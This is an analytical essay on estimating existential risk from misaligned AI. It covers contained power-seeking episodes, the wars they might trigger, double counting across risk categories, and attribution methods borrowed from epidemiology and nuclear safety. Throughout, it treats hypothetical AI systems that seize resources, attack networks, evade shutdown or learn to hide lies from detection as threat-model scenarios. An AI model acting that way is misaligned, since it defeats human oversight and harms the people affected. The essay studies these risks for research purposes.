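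*r* should be much smaller than *q* on average. Carlsmith's mildest example, a system that tries to open a Bitcoin wallet before the laboratory notices and shuts it down, would not start a war. An average also obscures the few cases that matter, so an estimator would do better to treat episodes involving weapons, warning systems or government communications separately.

The word "direct" in the definition of *s* keeps indirect damage from counting toward the trillion-dollar threshold in premise 4. Suppose an episode does $200 billion of damage and then causes a nuclear war. If the cost of the war also counts, power-seeking has done far more than a trillion dollars of damage and premise 4 is true. An estimator could adopt that reading, raise the probability of premise 4, and drop the extra term. But Carlsmith explained his threshold by comparing it with hurricanes and reactor accidents, so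 his 65% is probably a judgement about damage of that kind. Counting only direct damage leaves his estimate unchanged.

The extra term also makes the estimate less sensitive to an arbitrary threshold. Soares says a trillion dollars is "not all that huge a number these days" and offers to work with ten trillion. Raising the threshold moves some contained episodes out of *H*. The shorter formula then leaves out the wars those episodes set off, even though the actual risk is the same. The longer formula counts those wars in *s* × *r* instead, so the total doesn't change.

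### How far the causes reach

The obvious objection is that chains of causes have no natural end. A large AI incident would change elections, alliances, careers and marriages. Sixty years later, every head of government might be someone who would never have held office, or been born, without it. Any war they fought would have an AI incident in its history, so the estimate of AI risk would gradually come to include every war. Assigning each sequence to its initiating event, the first in the chain, settles which category a war belongs to but not how far down the chain to keep counting.

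The natural limit to try first is a but-for condition, which counts a catastrophe only if it would not have happened without the power-seeking. This excludes a war that country B had already planned for the spring. If two rogue systems each do enough to start the same war, however, neither is necessary for it, so testing one system at a time would wrongly exclude the war. Comparing the outcome with a world without any misaligned power-seeking solves this problem and is consistent with premise 5, which also treats power-seeking in aggregate.

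However, the but-for condition works surprisingly badly over long periods. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe in the century after an incident is 10%, and would also have been 10% without the incident. Suppose also that the incident changes history so much that whether a catastrophe happens with it is independent of whether one would have happened without it. Then in 9% of cases (10% × 90%) there is a catastrophe that would not have happened otherwise, and in another 9% the incident prevents one by chance. The inclusive count adds the first 9% to the risk from AI, even though the incident did not make a catastrophe more likely overall.

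Estimators can keep this error small by counting only catastrophes that begin within ten years of an episode. At a background risk of 10% a century, or roughly 0.1% a year, coincidence then adds at most about one percentage point to *q*. The window should cover the full ten years after the episode, even if that extends past Carlsmith's 2070 deadline.

Any time window is arbitrary, and a short one undercounts lock-in. A government might take emergency powers within a month of an AI attack but need thirty years to make itself impossible to remove. It helps to date a catastrophe from the first step towards it, here the emergency decree, rather than from the day recovery became impossible. An estimator could also give results for both a ten-year and a fifty-year window. If the results differ widely, readers will know that most of the estimate depends on slow processes that nobody can forecast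 well.

An alternative rule that requires the episode to have a large enough share of the causal influence, say half, would depend on how we list the causes and divide the influence among them. The shipping war would not have happened without each of four causes: the port system's attack, the loss of communications, the damaged warning system and two nuclear arsenals on alert. We could assign each cause all the influence, or a quarter if we divide it equally, and the equal shares would fall if a historian added a fifth cause.

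A more precise version uses probabilities. If an episode raises the chance of catastrophe from *a* to *b*, and prevents none that would otherwise have happened, then (*b* − *a*)/*b* of the catastrophes that follow such episodes are due to them. Requiring a share of at least one half means counting only episodes that at least double the risk. Perversely, this would count an episode in a calm decade that raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.3%, but not one in a tense decade that raises it from 5% to 8%, although the second adds fifteen times as much risk. Contained episodes are probably most dangerous when the world is already close to war, which is when this rule is most likely to exclude them.

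The share requirement is therefore not worth keeping. A but-for condition with a stated window is workable. The shipping war meets it easily because it came within weeks of the attack and neither government had been planning it. A war in 2130 between countries that did not exist at the time of the attack would fall outside either window, even if a historian could trace it back to the attack on the ports.

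## The case for measuring how much contained episodes change total risk

The inclusive count needs a rule for deciding which catastrophes to trace back to an AI episode, and even the workable rule needs an arbitrary time window. A third method avoids this problem by measuring how much total existential risk, from all sources, would fall if contained episodes did not happen. Nobody has to decide whether the shipping war was an AI catastrophe or a nuclear one, because the total includes it either way.

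This approach easily handles the case that was a problem for the but-for condition, where an incident changes later events without making a catastrophe more likely overall. Total risk is 10% with or without the incident, so the incident contributes nothing.

### Ord's risk factors

Toby Ord developed this approach in *The Precipice* for what he calls risk factors, such as war between great powers, which may not destroy humanity's future directly but can make other dangers worse. In a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he explained that a risk factor can be measured by asking how different total existential risk over the coming century would be if the factor were removed and the world were otherwise unchanged.

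If *T* is total risk as things stand and *T*₀ is total risk with the factor removed, the factor contributes *T* − *T*₀. This difference is negative for anything that makes the world safer, which Ord calls a security factor. He suggests better education might be one.

Toby Ord's main example is great-power war. He guesses that eliminating the chance of such a war would cut existential risk this century by about a tenth, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He puts the total risk at 1 in 6, so great-power war contributes about 1 in 60. That is far more than the 1 in 1,000 he estimates for nuclear war as a direct existential risk. If both guesses are right, most of the existential risk from great-power rivalry comes through other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and AI.

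To see why someone might prefer this measure, suppose that climate change contributes ten percentage points to existential risk. One point comes from warming so severe that society stops functioning, and nine come from international tensions that end in nuclear war. A defender of the narrow view would object that the two parts call for different remedies, since cutting emissions has little in common with disarmament, and would therefore count the nine points under nuclear war.

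But the nine points are only the part of the nuclear risk that depends on the climate. If the whole risk from nuclear war is 25%, solving climate change lowers it to 16% and also removes the one point of direct risk. Anyone deciding how much solving climate change is worth should therefore use ten points. That figure depends on what else people have already fixed. If disarmament had ended the nuclear risk first, solving climate change would remove only one point. This is also why the contributions of several factors can sum to more than the total.

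Ord's own figures for climate change are much closer together. He puts the direct risk at about 0.1% and the contribution as a risk factor at between 0.1% and 1%. He is also wary of the whole concept of risk factors, because almost everything that matters to society affects existential risk a little. He worries that people will use risk factors to justify work they already wanted to do and neglect more specific dangers. Contained AI episodes are a fairly specific danger, so this worry applies less to them than to education or international relations in general.

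### Gross and net effects

Measuring the change in total risk also accounts for any good an episode does. Suppose an AI system seizes part of a country's communications network, people shut it down, and the shock leads governments to regulate similar systems more strictly. The table gives invented probabilities for how the future ends with and without the episode.

| | Existential war | Later disempowerment by AI | Total |
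|---|---|---|---|
| With the episode | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| Without the episode | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| Change | +2 points | −4 points | −2 points |

Looking only at what follows the episode gives a gross indirect risk of 3%. The inclusive count subtracts the wars that would have happened anyway, which leaves 2%, provided the episode prevents no wars. Both figures make the episode look harmful, and it does raise the chance of war. But it lowers the chance of a later takeover by more, so total risk is two percentage points lower than it would have been without the episode.

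The inclusive formula counts both this benefit and the harm, but through different variables. The extra wars raise *q*, the probability of catastrophe by an indirect pathway. The improved regulation lowers *d*, the probability of disempowerment, which Carlsmith set with such responses in mind. Adding *H* × (1 − *d*) × *q* to his estimate can therefore give a correct total, but it would be a mistake to read the added term as the amount by which contained episodes increase total risk.

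An estimate of the net effect also has to cover all the futures that follow from the moment when people contain the episode. The 8.1% of probability that Carlsmith's numbers give to great harm without disempowerment covers only some of them. That branch excludes every world in which a later system took power by 2070, so it can't show whether an earlier episode made such takeovers less common.

Whether a contained episode raises or lowers total risk probably depends more on later AI risk than on war. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that a factor such as climate change might do most of its damage by slightly increasing the largest risks. On his estimates, an episode that made existential nuclear war ten times as likely would raise that risk from 0.1% to 1%, or 0.9 percentage points. Making catastrophe from unaligned AI a tenth less likely would lower that risk from 10% to 9%, which would more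 than offset the increase. Most superforecasters think AI takeover is much less likely than Ord does, and anyone who agrees with them should worry more about the war.

### What the button removes

The row without the episode needs a clearer description, because an episode might not happen for several reasons. The misaligned system might be running but never get a good opportunity. People would then have the same dangerous technology and less reason to fear it, so the chance of later disempowerment could be as high as 9%. Or developers might have built systems that did not seek power, in which case the risk of later disempowerment might be close to zero and total risk about 1%.

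Total risk in the world with the episode is two points lower than in the first of these worlds, and this difference is the effect of the episode itself. It is seven points higher than in the second, and that difference is the effect of the misalignment that caused the episode. Both comparisons are correct, but a funder of alignment research should care mostly about the second.

The forum post *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* shows why we can't choose which comparison to make from probabilities alone. If war makes the collapse of civilisation more likely, learning that civilisation has collapsed also makes it more likely that there was a war. Because this relation is symmetrical, the post's author doubts that risks and risk factors differ much. A reply, drawing on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, ties causation to what somebody could manipulate. For example, someone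 working on biological weapons policy would treat great-power conflict as an outside factor, while someone trying to prevent a war between India and Pakistan would treat bioterrorism as one.

An estimate for AI episodes should therefore name the change it assumes, such as better monitoring, safer objectives or luck. Ord's button is useful for measuring how important something is, but no such button exists, and *A Critique of The Precipice* objects that he says little about how tractable the various risks are.

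The choice of comparison also matters for whether people should want an episode that lowers total risk, since an alternative may lower it further. In the table, the benefit comes from what people learn, and they might be able to learn it with less harm. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists, among its open research questions, how to set up controlled scenarios that would serve as convincing warning shots. A demonstration that persuaded governments as thoroughly as the real episode, without taking down any networks, might leave a 1% risk of war and a 5% risk of disempowerment, for a total of 6%, which is lower than in either row. A demonstration might not be that persuasive, though, since governments can dismiss a laboratory test more easily than a disaster.

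### Do people learn from warnings?

Carlsmith gives several reasons to expect contained episodes to change total risk. Weak systems are easier to correct than strong ones and more likely to misbehave where somebody will catch them. If alignment is a serious problem, people should therefore see early versions of it, such as systems that lie, break out of test environments or take resources without permission. He thinks this would be strong evidence that the methods used to build them were not working. The earlier it came, the more time people would have to act on it.

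He also thinks people have a reasonable record of restraint with technology. In 1950, he would have predicted that nuclear weapons would spread further by 2021 than they did, and people have largely avoided human cloning for ethical reasons, though it might be technically possible.

His doubts are at least as persuasive. People can recognise a problem without being able to solve it, and an apparent solution may only hide it. If developers penalise a system for lying, for instance, it may learn to avoid only the lies that they would detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting which attempts would fail, so warnings may become rarer even if the systems are no safer. If ten quiet years follow an episode, people may conclude that they fixed the problem when the systems have only become more careful.

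Some developers would also go ahead despite the warning because they think the risk is small or the potential benefits justify it, and their competitors would feel pressure to do the same. Carlsmith compares this with climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, national governments were paying attention by the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse when Carlsmith wrote in 2021.

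Even a strong reaction may be the wrong one. Carlsmith says the retreat from nuclear power after its accidents was plausibly harmful on balance. Similarly, a government could respond to a rogue AI system by banning that kind of product without restricting more dangerous military systems.

Covid is a useful test of how much people learn from one disaster about the next. In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord describes the pandemic as a warning shot that produced "less of an immune response than expected". People who worked on biosecurity had expected a burst of spending followed by neglect, and had planned how to protect the money once interest faded. Instead, spending on defence against future pandemics was weak in Britain and weaker in the United States, and early unity soon gave way to political division. Ord says the pandemic may have killed more than 25 million people,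 half the toll in Carlsmith's example of a rogue system that humans eventually bring under control.

Unlike a pandemic, an AI attack would have an obvious culprit, if investigators could trace it, and there would be only a small number of companies to regulate. I expect this would help, but competition among those companies and their governments could cancel the advantage.

In the game-theoretic model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a warning shot changes little unless it changes what the competitors stand to gain or lose. It speeds up the race if they value their own success above a rival's. The exception is a warning severe enough to bring in new liability rules, or clauses that force a winner to share its gains. The model is abstract, but it implies that laws that change the incentives are more important to look for after an episode than expressions of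 alarm.

Preparation could reduce the harm even if nobody learns much. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes planning how to contain a rogue system, neutralise the threat and recover afterwards. It also recommends making infrastructure more resilient, arguing that this is politically easier than pausing AI progress because security engineering can begin immediately. Such work would mainly lower the 3% risk of war in the table.

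### What an episode reveals

An episode can raise a forecaster's estimate of total risk even while it makes the world safer. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord separates causal changes in risk from evidential ones, using climate change as his example. People lowered the risk itself by emitting less carbon than they would have otherwise. Scientists also narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. This made extreme warming look less likely, although the climate's sensitivity had not changed.

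A contained AI episode does both things at once. Suppose a forecaster thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy:

- If it is hard, there is a 45% chance of a contained episode, and total risk without one is 30%.
- If it is easy, there is a 5% chance of an episode, and total risk without one is 2%.

Suppose also that an episode always makes people more careful and cuts the risk by a fifth. After seeing one, the forecaster should be 90% sure that alignment is hard and put total risk at about 22%. If no episode happens, the estimate should be about 12%. In the worlds where an episode happens, the risk would have been about 27% without it, so the episode lowers the risk by about five points, even though the ten-point gap between the two estimates makes it look very harmful.

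The best forecasting evidence on such incidents has this problem. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants discussed the risk and forecast how various events before 2030 would change their probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The table gives each group's median forecasts if the event happens and if it does not.

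| Event before 2030 | Concerned: if it happens / if not | Sceptics: if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|
| A warning shot | 32% / 22% | 0.25% / 0.10% |
| Two warning shots with rising death tolls (ten-minute forecasts) | 37% / 23% | 0.32% / 0.10% |
| Two warning shots with rising death tolls (one-hour forecasts) | 17% / 23% | 1.3% / 0.10% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive system after it seeks power | 30% / 18% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
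| Major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% |

The participants gave the first figure in each pair directly, and the researchers calculated the second from their other answers.

Most of the events raise both groups' estimates, but this doesn't show that the events would cause more risk. Rosenberg and colleagues note that participants could read the question as asking only about the event's effect, or also about what the event would reveal about the world in 2030. Based on the written explanations, the researchers think most participants chose the second reading, so they decline to say whether participants thought a given event would be good or bad in itself.

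In the one-hour forecasts for two deadly incidents, the sceptics' estimate rose thirteenfold, while the concerned group's fell by about a quarter. A plausible explanation is that the sceptics would learn more from the incidents, because they had doubted that AI systems would do such things. The concerned group already expected dangerous systems, so for them the benefit of a strong public response could outweigh the bad news. But the concerned group's ten-minute forecasts moved in the opposite direction, and with 11 people in each group, it would be unwise to rely on either result.

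Some participants described the two effects when they considered the related question of whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. One concerned participant thought such a finding would make an adequate policy response more likely but would also mean that dangerous systems were arriving sooner, and could not tell which effect would be larger. Others in the group were reassured that the evaluators would have caught the problem.

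The forecasts also cover less than Ord's total. They include only catastrophes that AI causes, so a participant might have left out a nuclear war between governments that followed an AI incident. The definition of existential catastrophe includes extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, but not a permanent tyranny. An episode that led to such a tyranny would not raise the forecast.

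A second study from the institute points in the opposite direction from the concerned group's one-hour forecasts. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find events that would change their estimates of human extinction from AI by 2100. Experts who considered one kind of warning shot thought extinction would be more than twice as likely if that warning shot happened. But only four to six experts answered each question, and this warning shot involved AI systems taking administrative power, without necessarily killing anyone or destroying property. It might frighten experts more than it would frighten the public.

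To estimate the causal effect, a forecaster would need a different question. The question could describe a world in 2030 in detail, including how capable AI systems are and how often they seek power in tests, and then present two versions of the following year. In one, a system attacks a communications network and people shut it down after a week. In the other, an unrelated hardware fault stops the same system an hour before it would have attacked, and nobody finds out what it was about to do. The forecaster would give the probability of existential catastrophe from any cause in each version. Because both versions contain the same dangerous system, the difference between the two answers would be an estimate of the episode's effect, including the effect of whatever people learned from it.

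## How double counting arises and how to avoid it

Most authors list risks by source, as Ord does in *The Precipice*, and readers are tempted to add up the estimates. If the estimate for AI includes wars that AI episodes set off, and the estimate for war includes every war, the sum is too high because those wars are counted twice.

An invented example of 1,000 equally likely futures shows the error. In 50 of them AI systems permanently disempower humanity, and in 30 others there is an existential war. Contained AI episodes set off 6 of the wars, and the other 24 have nothing to do with misaligned power-seeking. If, for simplicity, every disempowerment is an existential catastrophe and there are no existential catastrophes besides these and the wars, then 80 futures end in catastrophe and the total risk is 8%.

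An AI researcher who takes the inclusive view counts 56 catastrophes: the 50 disempowerments and the 6 wars. A specialist in nuclear war counts 30. Both counts are correct, but adding them gives 86 catastrophes instead of 80, because the 6 wars are counted twice.

### Consistent ways to list the catastrophes

An author can avoid double counting by assigning each catastrophe to the mechanism that finally destroyed humanity's future, by assigning it to the event that started it, or by putting the overlap in a separate row.

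| Way of listing | AI | War | Wars set off by AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By final mechanism | 50 | 30 | (under war) | 80 |
| By initiating event | 56 | 24 | (under AI) | 80 |
| Overlap in its own row | 50 | 24 | 6 | 80 |
| Inconsistent | 56 | 30 | (under both) | 86 |

The narrow view of AI risk gives a figure of 50, and the inclusive view gives 56. The inclusive view avoids double counting as long as the figure for war falls to 24 when the figure for AI rises to 56. In practice, the two figures usually come from different people, and whoever estimated the risk from war may never have considered how many of the wars began with an AI system. Listing the overlap separately is safest, because readers can then work out either the narrow or the inclusive figures.

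The general rule is the inclusion-exclusion formula. If *A* is the event that misaligned power-seeking leads to an existential catastrophe, and *W* is the event that an existential war happens, then:

P(*A* or *W*) = P(*A*) + P(*W*) − P(*A* and *W*) = 5.6% + 3.0% − 0.6% = 8.0%

*Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches* (Bäckström, Krcal and Wang, 2024) gives the same rule for failures in nuclear plants. Simply adding the probabilities works only for events that exclude each other, because the last term, the probability that both occur, is then zero.

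With three headings, the formula adds the three totals, subtracts each pairwise overlap and adds back the overlap of all three. Suppose the combatants used engineered pathogens in 4 of the 30 wars, and an AI episode set off 1 of those 4. The totals would then be 56 for AI, 30 for war and 4 for pathogens, which sum to 90. The overlaps are 6 for AI and war, 4 for war and pathogens, and 1 for AI and pathogens. One future belongs under all three headings, so the combined total is 90 − 11 + 1 = 80.

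The number of possible overlaps grows quickly as headings are added. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* gives an example with five risk factors for death from oesophageal cancer, including smoking (39.1%) and alcohol (31.8%). The five percentages sum to 115.8%, even though some deaths have other causes. Five factors can combine in 26 ways, and when the paper counts these combinations separately, the factors acting singly account for 41.9% of deaths, the combinations for about 33%, and other causes for the remaining quarter.

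### How nuclear engineers classify an accident

Nuclear risk analysts have long had to decide which event in a sequence to count. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Rates of Initiating Events at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants 1988–2002* (2003) explains how analysts classified each unplanned reactor shutdown in two ways. Under one rule, the analyst assigns the first event in the sequence to one of 48 mutually exclusive categories. Under the other, the analyst records every listed event that could impair the removal of heat from the reactor, regardless of order.

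Suppose a reactor loses feedwater, shuts down, and then loses outside power. Classifying the shutdown by its first event records only the loss of feedwater, while classifying it by impact records both losses. Classifying by first event gives each shutdown one entry, so the entries add up to the number of shutdowns. Classifying by impact gives some shutdowns several entries and most shutdowns none.

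The NRC guidance on when to use each method carries over well to AI. First-event frequencies suit a model that already has a branch for what goes wrong next, and impact frequencies suit a model without one. The inclusive formula has a branch for war after a contained episode, the variable *q*, so only the 24 wars that start some other way should be added. A model of nuclear war with no branch for AI should use all 30. Each model works by itself, but adding their results counts the six wars that follow a contained episode twice.

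A weakness of classifying by first event is that the result depends on the list of categories. When the root cause of a shutdown matched no category, the analysts classified the shutdown by the next event in the sequence that did. If great-power rivalry led a government to deploy the AI system in a hurry and a war resulted, the war would count under rivalry if the author's list of existential risks included it, and under AI otherwise. The total is 80 either way, but these wars alone could put the figure for AI anywhere from 50 to 56. Whether a case with several causes should count as power-seeking at all is a separate question.

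Classifying catastrophes by final mechanism attributes each one entirely to its last cause. If an AI episode brings two countries to the edge of war and a false alarm then starts the war, this method attributes none of it to AI. Advertisers do the same when they credit a sale to the last advertisement the customer clicked. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* that this ignores earlier advertisements that made the customer more likely to respond.

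Estimating the overlap is harder than subtracting it. *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) describes how NRC staff accounted for overlap at a site with two nearly identical reactors. Each reactor has an estimated 12.5 core-damage accidents per 100,000 years of operation, so plain addition gives 25 for the site. But 1.3 of each reactor's accidents damage both cores, so the sum counts them twice. Subtracting 1.3 leaves 23.7 separate accidents.

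Individual cases vary widely around that average. Accidents that damage both cores make up about 5% or less of the risk from each kind of power loss, but all of the risk from the two strongest classes of earthquake. The overlap between AI catastrophes and wars probably varies similarly. It might be one war in five across all futures, as in the example, but much higher in futures where hostile governments rely on similar AI systems to run their forces.

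The NRC staff also had too little data on failures shared between reactors, so they used cautious generic values. For most kinds of shared component failure, they assumed that a failure at one reactor had a 20% chance of affecting the other. Anyone estimating how many wars start with an AI episode has even less data and will also have to guess, but readers can see and dispute the guess if it has its own row.

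### Contributions that exceed the total

Now suppose that all 30 wars required existing hostility between great powers, so the six that began with an AI episode required both the episode and the hostility. Suppose also, for now, that if one catastrophe is prevented in a future, no other takes its place.

Removing misaligned power-seeking would prevent 56 catastrophes, or 70% of the total. Removing the hostility would prevent 30, or 37.5%. These percentages add up to 107.5% because removing either cause would prevent the same six wars, so those wars count toward both percentages. Adding 56 and 30 gave the wrong total of 86, but each figure is correct for the number of catastrophes prevented if one cause disappeared and the other remained. The contributions of Ord's risk factors can add up to more than the total risk for the same reason.

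Epidemiologists often face this problem with attributable fractions. An attributable fraction is the share of cases that would disappear if nobody had been exposed to a given cause. In *On causal and preventive interdependence* (2023), Pearce and Greenland imagine 1,000 people exposed to both smoking and asbestos, of whom 35 get lung cancer. Smoking without asbestos would have caused 9 of these cases, and asbestos without smoking would have caused 4. One would have occurred with neither exposure, and the other 21 required both. Removing smoking would therefore prevent 30 cases (86%), and removing asbestos would prevent 25 (71%, though the paper prints 61%). The two fractions sum to 157% because each includes the 21 cases that required both exposures.

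The shares of a risk attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%, and their sum has no upper limit. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, recall that in the 1970s scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that workplace exposures cause as much as 40% of cancer. Critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for nearly all cases, which left much less than 40% for work. They were wrong because the same cancer can have both a workplace cause and a dietary one. Similarly, even if takeovers, pandemics and nuclear wars account for all existential risk, contained AI episodes could still contribute much of it.

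A common correction for double counting doesn't fit this case because it assumes that the factors act independently. *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* (Plass, Hilderink and colleagues, 2022) reports fractions for heart disease in the European Union that sum to 269%. It combines them by multiplying together the shares of disease that would remain after removing each factor, then subtracting the result from one, which gives about 97%. For power-seeking and hostility, the same formula gives 1 − (0.30 × 0.625), or about 81%, which implies that removing both causes would leave 15 of the 80 catastrophes, when it would actually leave none. The error arises because the formula puts the overlap between the two causes at 21 futures instead of the actual 6.

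The six wars are closer to what epidemiologists call mediation, where one factor acts through another. Plass and colleagues give the example of drinking too little milk, which a major study assumes is harmful only because it causes a lack of calcium. The joint effect of too little milk and too little calcium is then the effect of too little calcium. Similarly, a contained episode that ends civilisation through war adds nothing to a total that already includes every war. The episode still matters when deciding what to prevent, just as milk matters when trying to increase people's calcium intake.

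Overlap can also give people more than one way to prevent a catastrophe. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* notes that when a disease has several causes, people can choose where to intervene. Similarly, a diplomat and an alignment researcher could each prevent all six wars without the other's help.

Contributions can also add up to less than the total, for the same reason that the but-for condition fails when two rogue systems each do enough to start a war. If either cause alone had been enough to produce the six wars, neither would get credit for any of them. In a letter on *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gives a related warning that a group of components can be important to safety even when no single member is.

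### Dividing the credit

Some readers will still want shares that add up to 100%. The usual tool is the Shapley value, which economists devised to divide a jointly earned profit fairly. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes how computer scientists have since used it to measure responsibility. The method is to introduce the causes one at a time, record how many catastrophes each adds, and average over every possible order.

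Power-seeking without hostility produces 50 catastrophes, and hostility without power-seeking produces 24. Both together produce 80.

- If power-seeking comes first, it adds 50. If it comes second, it adds 80 − 24 = 56. Its average is 53.
- If hostility comes first, it adds 24. If it comes second, it adds 80 − 50 = 30. Its average is 27.

The shares sum to 80, and each cause gets three of the six wars. For *n* causes, let *v*(*S*) be the number of catastrophes when only the causes in the set *S* are present. The share of cause *j* is then a sum over every set *S* that doesn't contain *j*:

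share of *j* = Σ [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here |*S*| is the number of causes in *S*, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those causes come before *j*.

*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) lists four conditions that only this method satisfies. The shares must sum to the total, causes that always add the same amount must get equal shares, and a cause that never adds anything must get nothing. If an author splits the problem into two parts, each cause's shares in the parts must sum to its share in the whole.

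Luo and colleagues use a different method that gives the same result as the Shapley shares when there are two causes. In their data, the risk of lung cancer is 0.12% with neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. When each exposure is assessed separately, smoking accounts for 85% of the cancers among people with both exposures and asbestos for 79%. The researchers instead split responsibility equally wherever both exposures play a part, which attributes 52% to smoking, 46% to asbestos and 3% to neither.

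A Shapley share doesn't measure how much good removing a cause would do. *Null importance* (2026) makes this point about machine learning, where the Shapley value of an input averages its contribution over every combination of other inputs, so it differs from the effect of dropping that input while keeping the rest. Suppose one programme would prevent all the contained episodes in the example, and another, at the same cost, would prevent 4 of the 50 disempowerments. Shapley shares credit the first programme with preventing 3 catastrophes and the second with preventing 4. But hostility would remain, so the first would prevent 6, and a funder who relied on the shares would wrongly choose the second.

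Averaging can even hide an effect completely. For example, contained episodes might cause 4 wars if the great powers are hostile but prevent 4 catastrophes if they are friendly, because friendly governments respond by cooperating. The two effects average out, so the episodes' Shapley share is zero, even though preventing the episodes in a hostile world would still avert 4 wars.

Splitting the six wars equally between AI and hostility is only a convention for settling the argument. Rothman and Greenland describe a breed of chicken that develops yellow legs only if it has certain genes and eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds will think the condition is genetic, while one who keeps only the susceptible breed and varies the feed will blame the diet. Rothman and Greenland conclude that there is no reasonable way to divide the causation between genes and diet. Similarly,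 an analyst who compares equally hostile decades will blame the AI episodes for the six wars, while one who compares friendly and hostile countries after similar episodes will blame the hostility. The equal split also depends on the list of causes, as the equal shares in the shipping war did. If hostility counts as two causes and both were necessary for the six wars, the share for AI falls from three wars to two.

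Shapley values are also difficult to apply in practice. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses them to trace an extreme event among interacting agents to individual actions, which requires knowing the risk for different subsets of those actions, measured against a safe baseline. For the six wars, forecasters would have to estimate the number of catastrophes in a world with AI episodes but no hostility, and they have little practice with worlds like that.

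A funder choosing between programmes should compare total risk with and without each one. This follows the approach of the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which considers importance measures somewhat arbitrary and prefers to judge a decision by its effect on the overall frequency of accidents. Shapley values are better suited to dividing a bill or making a chart that has to sum to 100%.

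### A future can end only once

A world that avoids an AI takeover in 2045 can still have a nuclear war in 2060, so we can't generally assume, as we have so far, that a future that avoids one catastrophe is safe from the rest. Statisticians call such dangers competing risks because whichever happens first prevents the others.

Of the 944 futures that power-seeking does not end, 24 (about 2.5%) have an existential war. If the 56 that it does end would face the same risk of war without it, about 1.4 of them would end in war anyway, and removing power-seeking would prevent about 54.6 catastrophes rather than 56. The correction is larger if the same conditions produce both dangers. For example, governments in an arms race might deploy unsafe AI systems and also be likely to fight. If a quarter of the 56 futures would end in war anyway, removing power-seeking would prevent only 42 catastrophes.

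Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* gives the two kinds of figure separate names. An etiologic fraction measures the cases that an exposure causes, and an excess fraction measures the cases that would not have occurred without it. Here power-seeking causes 56 catastrophes, but the excess is 42. The tables of 50 and 30 or 56 and 24 correctly describe how futures end, but a funder can't use them to work out how many futures would survive if one of the causes were removed.

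Nuclear analysts have two measures of a component's importance that can differ in a similar way. For example, a system might have three components, each broken half the time, and fail whenever at least two are broken. Of the eight equally likely combinations of working and broken components, four cause the system to fail, and component A is broken in three of those four. Fussell-Vesely importance therefore gives A 75%. But in one of those three, the other two components are also broken, so the system would have failed even if A had worked. If A never broke, only half of the system failures would disappear, so fractional contribution gives A 50%. Bäckström and colleagues recommend fractional contribution for setting priorities.

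The size of the correction also depends on the period the estimate covers. At a constant 0.1% annual risk of existential war, about 10% of the futures spared a takeover would suffer such a war within a century, and about 63% within a thousand years. Over a long enough period, removing any single danger would only postpone catastrophe unless people also reduced the others. Postponement still has value, since a catastrophe in 2900 is better than one in 2050. Rothman and Greenland likewise count a factor as a cause of disease even if the disease would otherwise have appeared later. But an estimator should say whether a future counts as saved if it ends later within the period.

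Competing risks also make a phrase like "a 20% risk of existential war" ambiguous. It could mean the chance that war ends humanity's future, or the chance of such a war if no other catastrophe comes first. Only the first can be added directly to the chance that AI ends humanity's future. Someone who accepts Soares's quick estimate of 69% for AI takeover, and thinks war has a 20% chance in the futures without one, should put the total at 69% + (31% × 20%), or about 75%. Plain addition gives 89%. The difference is slight at the low probabilities in the example, where 5% and 3% combine to 7.85% rather than 8%.

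### Adding up conditional probabilities

A commenter on an online forum proposed a shortcut for risk factors such as great-power war. The commenter calculates the probability of extinction given a war by adding the probability of extinction given a war and an engineered pandemic, the probability given a war and transformative AI, and so on for the other direct hazards. The idea is sensible, but the formula is wrong if read literally.

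Suppose that contained AI episodes happen in 100 of the 1,000 futures. A great-power war follows in 20 of these, and 6 of those wars cause existential catastrophe. In another 10, a different AI system later tries to take over, and 4 of the attempts succeed. Those 4 are among the 50 disempowerments. The probability of existential catastrophe given an episode and a war is 6 out of 20, or 30%. Given an episode and a later takeover attempt, it is 4 out of 10, or 40%. The proposed sum is 70%, but only 10 of the 100 futures, or 10%, end in existential catastrophe.

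The sum leaves out how likely each hazard is once an episode has happened. Weighting by those probabilities gives the right answer:

(20% × 30%) + (10% × 40%) = 6% + 4% = 10%

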